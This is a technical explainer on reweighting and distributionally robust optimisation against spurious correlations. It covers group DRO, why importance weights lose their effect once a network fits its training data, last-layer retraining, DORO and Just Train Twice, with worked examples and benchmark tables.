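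Group DRO can fail even when every kind of test example also occurs in training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) illustrates this with coloured digits from several sources. Suppose the colour matches the label in 90% of images from one source and 80% from another. If the sources are the groups, every mixture of them has a match rate between 80% and 90%. A test set with a match rate of 10% is therefore outside the uncertainty set, even though training includes every combination of colour and label. In the paper's experiment, the model with the lowest worst-case training loss still relied on colour and did badly when the relation was reversed. Defining the groups by colour and label, as Sagawa and colleagues do with backgrounds and birds, would make the reversed test set one of the possible mixtures.

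The paper's own method allows negative weights, so it can go beyond mixtures of the observed groups. For losses of 0.1 and 1.5, weights of −1 and 2 give an objective of 2.9. The method therefore penalises differences between the groups' losses, and it may even raise the lower loss to reduce the difference. But a background that never occurs in the training data still gets no weight.

The four-square problem by Fang and colleagues shows why weighting can succeed or fail on unseen cases. The two training squares are on the left. The correct weight (the test density divided by the training density) is one half in both, so weighting gives the same solution as ERM. The classifier learns to separate the top from the bottom and extends this boundary to the right. It succeeds if the squares on the right follow the same pattern, but if the pattern is reversed there, its accuracy over all four squares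 is 50%.

Their remedy is to use a few labelled examples from the test distribution. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the test distribution that lies within the training support. The test loss is then $\alpha$ times the loss on that part plus $(1-\alpha)$ times the loss on the rest. Weighted training data can estimate the first loss, but the second requires the new examples, because no weighting of the training data can cover inputs outside its support. In an experiment with red digits in training and red, green and blue ones in testing, only this method produced a model that used all the colour channels.

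Reweighting can still help on cases absent from the training data by changing which features the model uses. A classifier that relies on the bird's shape may recognise the bird on snow. Another classifier could use the bird's shape on land and water but call everything on snow a waterbird. The two have equal losses on every training image, and therefore under every weighting. Which one training produces depends on the network's architecture, its earlier training and the optimisation procedure.

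Evidence suggests that group DRO mostly changes how a network uses its features and does little to improve them. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) replaced only the last layer of trained networks, fitting the new one on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, this raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90%. The ERM network had already learned to represent the birds, but its original last layer gave too much weight to the background. Across six datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points once the last layer had been replaced.

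Better features can then matter more than a better weighting method. With a newer pre-trained network, ERM followed by the same last-layer procedure reached 97% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues reached 89.1% by discarding images from the larger groups until all four were the same size, which left only 224 training images. A network could hardly learn to recognise birds from so few images, so most of the useful features must have come from pre-training on ImageNet.

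The evidence for this account is weaker outside the standard datasets. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that the last-layer procedure could improve performance on the worst group in medical data but remained susceptible to spurious correlations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected models more strongly than replacing the last layer, though it took longer to converge. Group DRO also had more training data in that comparison, but the same number of minority examples. On one synthetic dataset, it raised accuracy on the minority groups from almost zero to about half, while accuracy on the majority groups fell.

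## Why reweighting loses its effect when a network fits all its training data

If a network's loss $\ell_i$ is zero on every training example, then its weighted loss $\sum_i w_i\ell_i$ is also zero for any non-negative weights $w_i$. No other network can do better, because losses are never negative, so the same network minimises the ERM objective, every reweighted version of it and the group DRO objective. Large networks routinely come close to this state, called interpolation. The ERM networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group, so group DRO could improve almost nothing on the training data.

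Many different networks fit the same training data, some by recognising the birds and others by using the background and memorising the exceptions. The weights could still affect which of these networks training finds, but in a linear model they don't.

### The linear case

Take a model $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$ with more features than training examples, and the squared loss $\tfrac12(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$. At each step, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ makes the update

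$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-\theta\cdot x_i)\,x_i.$$

Each gradient descent step adds some multiple of each input $x_i$ to $\theta$. If $\theta$ starts at zero, it therefore always has the form $a_1x_1+\dots+a_nx_n$. The weights affect the coefficients, but they cannot take $\theta$ outside the span of the inputs. When the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one vector in the span fits all the labels. If the training loss goes to zero, gradient descent must converge to that vector, whatever the weights are.

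For example, let $x_1=(1,0,1)$ have the label 1 and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ the label −1. A combination $a_1x_1+a_2x_2$ predicts $2a_1+a_2$ for the first example and $a_1+2a_2$ for the second. These equal the labels only if $a_1=1$ and $a_2=-1$, so the solution is $\theta=(1,-1,0)$ whatever positive weights the two examples have. Other vectors, such as $(2,0,-1)$ and $(0,-2,1)$, fit both examples but are not combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

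The weights do affect the path that training takes. With $\eta=0.05$ and weights of 1 and 9, the first step gives $\theta=(0.05,-0.45,-0.40)$. The prediction for the second example is then −0.85, which is nearly right, but the prediction for the first is −0.35, which has the wrong sign. After 100 steps, both predictions are within 0.001 of their labels, and the weights have almost no remaining effect.

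Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that this holds even if the weights change during training, as they do in group DRO. The proof requires linearly independent inputs and a training loss that goes to zero, which happens if every example's weight settles at a positive value and the learning rate is small enough. As a check, they trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all ended at the same parameters.

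The end point does depend on the inputs and on where training starts. Suppose the training set also contains a copy of $x_1$ with its first feature set to zero, $(0,0,1)$, and the same label. Only $(0,-2,1)$ fits all three examples, and training on the original two could not have reached it under any weighting. Zhai and colleagues accordingly list data augmentation and pre-training among the more promising ways to improve robustness.

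Zhai and colleagues also extend the result to very wide neural networks trained with the squared loss. The parameters of such a network move so little during training that it behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output at initialisation. As the width grows, the difference between the predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network shrinks to zero. The features of ordinary networks change much more during training, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem is only indirect evidence about ordinary networks.

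### What a penalty on the parameters changes

Regularisation can stop the model from fitting the data exactly, which gives the weights errors to act on. Add a ridge penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the weighted loss, and let $e_i=y_i-\theta\cdot x_i$ be the error on example $i$. At the minimum, the gradient of the penalty balances that of the loss:

$$\mu\,\theta=\sum_i w_ie_ix_i.$$

With $\mu=1$, the two-example problem then reduces to two equations:

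$$(1+2w_1)\,e_1+w_2e_2=1,\qquad w_1e_1+(1+2w_2)\,e_2=-1.$$

The table gives the size of the errors for this penalty and for a much weaker one.

| Penalty $\mu$ | Weights | Error on first example | Error on second example | Solution $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any positive | 0 | 0 | (1, −1, 0) |
| 0.01 | 1 and 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | (0.990, −0.990, 0) |
| 0.01 | 1 and 9 | 0.010 | 0.001 | (0.993, −0.996, −0.003) |
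| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| 1 | 1 and 9 | 0.583 | 0.083 | (0.583, −0.750, −0.167) |

With a penalty of 1, raising the second weight to 9 reduces the second error from 0.5 to 0.083 and raises the first to 0.583. This also increases the total weight, which weakens the penalty in relative terms. With weights of 0.2 and 1.8, which keep the total at 2, the errors are 1.05 and 0.26, so the trade-off between the examples is steeper than it appears in the table.

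With a penalty of 0.01, reweighting barely affects the solution. Zhai and colleagues prove a general version of this for wide networks. If the training loss of the regularised model falls below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of an unregularised ERM model by at most $O(\sqrt\varepsilon)$. A penalty therefore has to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse before reweighting can have much effect.

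### Group DRO with and without strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in large networks. They trained networks with ERM and group DRO, first with the usual settings, then with a much stronger penalty, and then with early stopping, which ends training after a few epochs. For the stronger penalty, they raised the coefficient from 0.0001, the usual value for a ResNet-50, to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

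| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

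Regularisation alone does not solve the problem, since it made ERM worse on both image datasets. A network that cannot fit all its training data must get some examples wrong, and the training objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty on CelebA, ERM classified only 40.4% of its worst group correctly in training, while group DRO classified 93.4% correctly. Both accuracies were fairly similar on the test set. For the language model on MultiNLI, a stronger penalty gave similar or worse results, and only early stopping helped.

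Waterbirds is an exception to the theory. With standard regularisation, group DRO beat ERM by 16.9 points, although both networks classified every training image correctly. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, even when training accuracy is perfect.

### Cross-entropy and the margin

With cross-entropy, a network can always lower its loss on a correctly classified example by becoming more confident. In a linear classifier with labels 1 and −1, the norm of $\theta$ therefore keeps growing. But the predicted class depends only on the direction of $\theta$, so reweighting can change predictions only if it changes that direction.

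Let $m_i=y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$ be the margin of example $i$, which is positive if the classifier is right. When the margin is large, the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

A weight of 9 is thus equivalent to reducing the example's margin by $\log 9\approx2.2$, and this reduction matters less as the margins grow. In the two-example problem with weights of 1 and 9, suppose we choose the classifier with the lowest weighted loss among those of a given length. When its first margin is 5, its second is about 7.1, or 40% larger. When the first is 100, the second is about 102.2, or 2% larger. As the length grows, the classifier's direction approaches the one with equal margins, which is again $(1,-1,0)$.

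This limit is the max-margin classifier, the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why whole-number weights cannot change it. A weight of 9 is the same as nine copies of the example, and extra copies do not move the points that determine the boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed the theory for fixed weights in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and Zhai and colleagues extended it to weights that vary during training.

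Convergence to this limit can be extremely slow. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, cite a worst-case bound on the distance from the max-margin direction after $t$ steps, which is proportional to $\log\log t/\log t$. Increasing $t$ from ten thousand to a million reduces this ratio only from 0.24 to 0.19. When they trained linear classifiers on the features of real networks, the direction was still some way from the limit after ten times the usual number of steps. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about training runs of normal length, where the effect of the weights has to be determined by experiment.

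### How long the weights matter in deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and measured the share of test images the network labelled as dogs. This share depended strongly on the weights early in training, but had no clear relation to them after 1,000 epochs. The result was the same when they mislabelled 5% of the training images, so it does not depend on the true classes being perfectly separable.

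On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. This comparison overstates the agreement among the weighted models, because each of their predictions was a majority vote over nine runs, which removes much of the randomness. The result still suggests that the weights had little influence by the end of training.

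The effect of reweighting began to fade only long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, and its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights. BERT is usually fine-tuned for three or four epochs, so training ends while the weights still affect its predictions. This fits the MultiNLI result, where group DRO helped only with early stopping.

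Regularisation with a penalty on the squared parameters preserved some of the influence of the weights, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton attribute this to the size of the parameters, which only the penalty limits. A residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, was also still sensitive to the weights after 1,000 epochs, but it lost this sensitivity without batch normalisation. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why. The ResNet-50 in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues also had batch normalisation, which might account for the gain on Waterbirds, but the same architecture showed no gain on CelebA.

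Byrd and Lipton raise a practical objection to relying on a penalty. The weights are supposed to express how much each example should count, but their effect then depends on the strength of the penalty. In the ridge example, a ratio of 9 to 1 has a large effect at $\mu=1$ and almost none at $\mu=0.01$. The usual derivation of the weights doesn't determine the right penalty, so practitioners have to tune it on validation data.

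### Why larger networks can do worse on rare groups

The results so far explain why weighting might stop helping, but not why an interpolating network would rely on the spurious feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the model's size to study this, while keeping each group's weight inversely proportional to the group's size, in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*.

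One experiment on CelebA varied the width of a ResNet-10 from 1 unit to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. Wide networks had no training error, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%. An experiment on Waterbirds fitted linear classifiers to random combinations of features from a fixed network. The best classifier used 90 combinations and had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while none with zero training error did better than 42.4%. Average error improved with size in both experiments, so choosing a model by average error alone would have favoured the larger ones.

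One explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise few examples. Suppose 300 of 3,000 training images show a bird on an unusual background, and the bird's shape gives the wrong answer for 15% of images. A network that relies on the background must memorise the 300 exceptions, while one that relies on shape must memorise 450 images. Training therefore favours the background, even though it gives the wrong answer for every new exception. Weighting the exceptions more heavily does not change how many images either network must memorise.

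A linear model memorises an example by giving weight to noise unique to that example, which makes its parameter vector longer. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a classifier using the spurious feature can fit the data with a parameter vector whose squared length grows with the number of minority examples, while the squared length for any classifier using only the genuine feature grows with the total number of examples. The max-margin classifier has the shortest parameter vector that separates the data with a fixed margin, so a large enough majority pushes it towards the spurious feature.

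Simulations support this account. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did best when noise replaced the spurious feature. Larger models also did better when the groups were equal in size. The theorem is much narrower because it requires the majority to make up at least 99.95% of the data. In that setting, large models have a worst-group error of at least two thirds, whereas a small one can stay below a quarter.

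### Discarding majority examples

If the memorisation account is right, one remedy is to discard majority examples until the groups are the same size. This can change which solution requires the least memorisation, which reweighting cannot do, although it seems wasteful. In the example with 3,000 images, it leaves 300 with the usual background and 300 with the unusual one. A network that relies on the background must still memorise 300 images, but one that relies on shape now has to memorise only 90.

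Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where balancing the groups leaves 3.4% of the training set.

| Model and training | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, all the data, group weights | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large network, 3.4% of the data | 11.1% | 15.1% |

With balanced data, making the network larger reduced both errors. Byrd and Lipton had also found that discarding examples of one class clearly changed a network's predictions, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change.

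*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a further reason for discarding data, based on the max-margin classifier. This classifier's boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and if the noise has heavy tails, a large group usually contains more extreme examples than a small one. The paper proves that reducing all groups to the same size improves the worst group's error under such noise.

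Idrissi and colleagues got good results with fixed weights in their comparison, which seems to conflict with these findings. But they selected models by worst-group validation accuracy, which can favour settings where the weights still have an effect. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it, and they recommend balancing because it is fast and adds no hyperparameters.

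The difference between the methods becomes clearer with longer training. Hill and colleagues balanced the groups in three ways: sampling the rare groups more often, raising the weight of their losses, and discarding data. They tracked worst-group accuracy during training. On CelebA and CivilComments, it dropped sharply both with more frequent sampling and with higher weights. On MultiNLI, it dropped sharply with higher weights. They report no such drop when they discarded data.

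Discarding examples generally gave the lowest average accuracy in these tests, because the network had less to learn from. It can also harm rare groups if it balances only the labels. Waterbirds has about 3,680 landbirds and 1,110 waterbirds, so balancing the two labels means removing about 70% of the landbirds. Only about 184 landbirds appear on water, and roughly 56 of these would remain.

### Losses with heavier tails and unequal margins

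Wang and colleagues argue that the problem lies in cross-entropy rather than in interpolation. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows, which is why a weight amounts to a fixed shift in the margin. They use a loss that falls more slowly, as a power of the margin. In its simplest form, the loss is $1/m$ for margins above 1 and a rescaled logistic loss below. They prove that, on separable data, gradient descent then approaches the direction that minimises

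$$\sum_i\frac{w_i}{(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)^{\alpha}},\qquad \|\theta\|=1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the power. The weights are part of this limit. In the two-example problem with weights of 1 and 9 and $\alpha=1$, the second margin ends up about 2.6 times as large as the first, however long $\theta$ becomes.

The usual weights are not necessarily the best ones for this loss. Wang and colleagues analyse a problem with two classes in very many dimensions, where one class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other and the test set is balanced. They prove that, under their conditions, a weight of about $\tau^3$ on the rare class (the standard weight would be $\tau$) makes the test error go to zero as the problem grows. The max-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth if the imbalance is severe enough. The weight is cubed because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so each example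 contributes to the classifier in proportion to the cube root of its weight. If the rare class has a tenth as many examples, each must contribute 10 times as much for the two classes to contribute equally, which takes a weight of 1,000.

The experiments on real networks used CIFAR-10 with ten times as many cats as dogs, and 2% of CelebA, in which the smallest group had 33 images. The networks trained without regularisation until well past perfect training accuracy, and each run was repeated ten times. With the same weights, the new loss significantly beat cross-entropy on both datasets, by up to 9 points of test accuracy. Squaring the weights on CelebA improved the new loss further, but raising the weights to a higher power did little for cross-entropy. Early stopping helped both losses, and the new loss then had a statistically significant advantage only on CIFAR-10. At least on CelebA,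 ordinary cross-entropy with early stopping therefore gives much of the new loss's benefit.

Training can also target a larger margin on rare classes or groups directly. An additive correction replaces the margin $m$ with $m-\Delta$ in the loss. With cross-entropy this is equivalent to a weight of $e^{\Delta}$, so its effect fades in the same way. A multiplicative correction replaces $m$ with $m/s$. If $s=3$ for the second example, training approaches a classifier whose margin on that example is three times its margin on the first, and this ratio does not fade. Zhai and colleagues note that only the multiplicative part of such corrections affects the classifier that training approaches.

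The results of Wang and colleagues do not closely match this distinction. On the cats and dogs data, a purely additive correction did about as well as their own loss, even though all the networks had fitted their training data. A method that combined both corrections scored 2 points higher, but the confidence intervals overlapped. This method reached only 58.6% accuracy in a first search over the published settings, and the settings that later raised this by 10 points were close to those of the purely additive method. A correction that vanishes in the limit can evidently still help in a training run of practical length.

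On CelebA, the new loss and the combined correction had similar test accuracy. When Wang and colleagues added group DRO to each, the new loss did 8 points better on the worst group than the combined correction. They also call ordinary cross-entropy on balanced, subsampled data a strong baseline, so a more elaborate loss is worth its extra hyperparameters only if it beats discarding examples.

### Retraining only the last layer

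Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson avoid the problem by keeping the rest of the network fixed and fitting a new last layer to group-balanced held-out data. This method, deep feature reweighting, is the one Izmailov and colleagues applied to ERM networks. The network has not fitted the held-out examples, so its errors on them still show where it relies on the wrong feature. The method balances the data by discarding examples, so the balance remains even if the new layer fits all the remaining ones.

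Later work reported gains even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training set, which the argument about balance does not explain. Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, a state in which the features of all training images in a class converge to the class mean. Majority groups dominate that mean, so the original last layer would be biased towards them. The features of held-out images do not collapse, so a new max-margin classifier fitted to them might treat the groups more fairly.

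The measurements did not support this. The spread of features within classes, relative to the distance between classes, stayed well above zero even after more than three times the usual training, and it was similar on training and held-out data. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.29 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

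They then tested whether group balance alone could explain the gains. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the first stage of training and for the held-out set, and kept the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM networks on the held-out examples. Retraining the last layer generally improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and reduced it when the held-out set was worse balanced. On CivilComments, retraining at a given ratio gave almost the same worst-group accuracy as ERM on data with that ratio.

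When the four datasets kept their natural proportions and classes were not balanced, retraining was never clearly better than ERM. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to hidden improvements in balance. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the ERM networks were trained with a form of class balancing that lowers worst-group accuracy, which left retraining more room to improve on them. Another variant gives more weight to held-out examples on which the first network does badly, and these come disproportionately from the minority groups.

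Retraining the last layer can also make up for a bad first stage of training. When Hill and colleagues gave the rare class in CelebA a higher weight throughout ERM training, worst-group accuracy was very poor. Fitting a new last layer on class-balanced data brought it to within one standard deviation of the best ERM result. Evidently, the features were still good enough and the damage was mostly in the last layer.

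Equal groups are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the held-out groups approached equal size, and Hill and colleagues cite work showing that the best mixture there contains more majority examples. On CelebA, balancing the groups by discarding majority examples from the held-out set consistently worked better than sampling or weighting the minority more heavily. The method saves labelling effort because it needs group labels only for the held-out examples.

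## Reweighting when groups are unknown, mislabelled or in competition

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need group labels, which often nobody has recorded. The operator of a speech recogniser, for instance, rarely knows its users' accents and may not know which accents to worry about. One response is to take the worst case over individual examples rather than groups. Another is to infer the groups from a first model's mistakes.

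### The worst case over individual examples

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the mean loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples. It is also a DRO objective, because it equals the highest weighted loss when no example may count more than $1/\alpha$ times as much as in ERM:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_q\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\ell_i,\qquad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\qquad \sum_i q_i=1.$$

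If a group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, these limits allow all the weight to go to that group, so its mean loss cannot exceed the CVaR. Minimising the CVaR therefore minimises an upper bound on the mean loss of every such group, even if nobody knows the group exists.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use the chi-squared divergence instead. With $w_i=nq_i$, their uncertainty set contains all weights for which the average of $(w_i-1)^2$ is at most $r$. They prove that the worst-case loss over this set bounds the loss of every group if $r=(1/\alpha-1)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group. For a minority of 5%, that makes $r=361$. A radius of 19 would be enough, since a distribution containing only that minority has a divergence of $1/\alpha-1=19$. A radius of 361 also includes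 distributions that put all their weight on any 0.28% of the examples, so using the theorem's radius would make training much more pessimistic than necessary.

When a KL divergence defines the uncertainty set, the worst-case weights are proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$. The temperature $\tau$ falls as the set grows, which concentrates the weight on the highest losses.

None of these objectives distinguishes a rare case from a wrong label. Suppose five images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0. The fourth is a waterbird on land, and the fifth is a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird. The table shows the worst-case weights when each uncertainty set is just large enough to allow all the weight to be split equally between any two images. This means $\alpha=0.4$, a chi-squared radius of 1.5 or a KL radius of 0.92.

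| Objective | Three easy images, together | Rare bird | Wrong label | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.88 |
| CVaR | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Chi-squared | 11% | 23% | 67% | 2.24 |
| KL | 9% | 8% | 82% | 2.56 |

The mislabelled image gets at least half the weight under all three DRO objectives, and under KL the rare bird gets less weight than it does in ERM. A loss of 3.0 means that the network assigns the wrong label a probability of 5%. If the network improved and lowered this probability to 1%, the loss would rise to 4.6, and the mislabelled image would get even more weight under the chi-squared and KL objectives.

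### Outliers and how to limit them

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in practice. They trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset of 5,049 training examples for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Both CVaR and chi-squared DRO did worse than ERM, and their test accuracy fluctuated during training while their losses fell steadily. The researchers then trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had deleted 1,000. On the remaining data, both DRO methods were stable and accurate. This is not strong evidence by itself, because the procedure deletes exactly the examples that DRO emphasises, whether or not their labels are wrong. More convincingly, when they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM got only slightly worse, while both DRO methods became much less accurate and unstable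 again.

Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), leaves out the fraction $\epsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and applies the DRO objective to the rest. With $\epsilon=0.2$, DORO would leave out the mislabelled image among the five, and CVaR at $\alpha=0.4$ would then give the rare bird 62.5% of the weight. With $\epsilon=0.4$, DORO would leave out the rare bird as well.

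The table shows accuracy on the worst predefined group, with 95% confidence intervals. CelebA has 16 overlapping groups here instead of the usual four, so the results are not comparable with those in earlier tables.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 68.2 ± 0.3% | 69.1 ± 0.1% | 67.3 ± 0.6% | 69.2 ± 0.1% |
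| CelebA | 53.9 ± 2.0% | 66.4 ± 2.3% | 72.2 ± 3.1% | 67.8 ± 3.2% | 68.3 ± 1.8% |
| CivilComments | 64.6 ± 2.5% | 63.9 ± 4.4% | 68.0 ± 2.1% | 65.6 ± 1.5% | 67.2 ± 2.5% |

DORO improved every average, though the intervals overlap on CivilComments and for the chi-squared version on CelebA. On COMPAS, the advantage over ERM is less than half a point. DORO also reduced fluctuation during training on CelebA, but the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs was still 16.8 points under CVaR, compared with 8.6 for ERM.

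The theory is weaker than these gains suggest. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss is at most the larger of three times the trimmed CVaR and $3\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}/\alpha$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the mean squared loss. For a group the size of the waterbirds on land and 1% of outliers, the second quantity is about $25\sigma$, too large to be useful. The best $\alpha$ on CelebA was also far from the theory's, at around 0.25 although the smallest group makes up only 0.8% of the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data, because it filters by a rule of thumb.

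*Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues, 2023) keeps the high-loss examples but limits their weights. Its method, RGD, computes KL weights in each batch and clips them at a maximum. In the five-image example, capping every weight at the one for a loss of 1.0 would reduce the wrong label's share from 82% to 32%. The rare bird would also get 32%, so clipping reduces the effect of a wrong label but does not identify it. Kumar and colleagues argue that DORO wastes data by guarding against a malicious adversary, when most outliers are accidental.

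RGD reportedly improves average performance by 1.0 point on ImageNet with a vision transformer, 1.9 on a collection of language tasks and 0.7 on DomainBed, a collection of tests on unseen domains. The theory behind RGD concerns very small uncertainty sets, for which DRO roughly minimises the average loss plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\text{variance of the loss}/n}$. This helps a model generalise from limited data, but it does not guarantee good performance on a small group.

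Some methods for noisy data instead minimise the loss over the most favourable distribution in the set. In the example, with the same temperature as before, this would reduce the wrong label's weight to 1%, but it would also reduce the rare bird's weight from 20% to 11%. A method that uses only the loss of each example cannot both favour rare cases and ignore wrong labels.

Ordinary training is not immune to label noise either. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, extend the memorisation argument to wrong labels. Let a spurious feature match the true label in a fraction $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, and flip a fraction $\eta$ of the labels at random. A network that uses the genuine feature has to memorise the $n\eta$ flipped examples. A network that uses the spurious feature has to memorise

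$$n\big[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)+\gamma\eta\big]=n\eta+n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

For 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.95$, a network that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise 50 more examples than one that relies on the genuine feature when the labels are clean, but only 30 more when 20% are wrong. Label noise therefore reduces the advantage of learning the genuine feature. Group DRO with known groups was robust to this effect in synthetic experiments. On real datasets with added label noise, Qiao and Low found that neither group DRO nor similar methods clearly outperformed ERM.

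### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the errors of one network to choose the weights for another. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM for $T$ epochs, stopping before it can fit all the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Make a new training set in which each example from the error set appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.
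4. Train a second network on this set with ERM.

The method relies on a network learning the spurious feature early and the exceptions later. If $T$ is too large, the first network memorises the exceptions and the error set is nearly empty. Liu and colleagues used $T=60$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}=100$ on Waterbirds, $T=1$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}=50$ on CelebA, and $T=2$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}=6$ on both text datasets.

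On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These 49 images made up 19.1% of the error set, so the set had about 257 images in total. The other groups' shares can also be estimated from the published figures.

| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set | Share after repeating the error set 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 19% | 16% |
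| Landbirds on water | 4% | 27% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 1% | 13% |

Before the repetition, 85% of the birds on water and 2% of those on land are waterbirds. Afterwards, the figures are about 67% and 56%, so the background is only weakly related to the label. Over half the images in the error set are of waterbirds on water, which the background should have helped the network to classify. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network misclassified them because waterbirds are rare overall. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group gave 86%, almost the same as the original accuracy. The benefit thus comes from the mix of groups, not from finding especially informative images.

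| Dataset | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: CVaR | Worst group: JTT | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ERM | Average: JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

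On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. But Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM better, and their networks came within two points of JTT on Waterbirds and CelebA, though not on the two text datasets. Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments.

JTT and CVaR both emphasise examples with high losses, but JTT does much better. One difference is that JTT fixes its error set in advance, while CVaR chooses new examples at every step. As the network fits the examples CVaR has selected, their losses fall and CVaR selects others. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the selected examples swung between 1% and 10%. When Liu and colleagues updated JTT's error set every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50.

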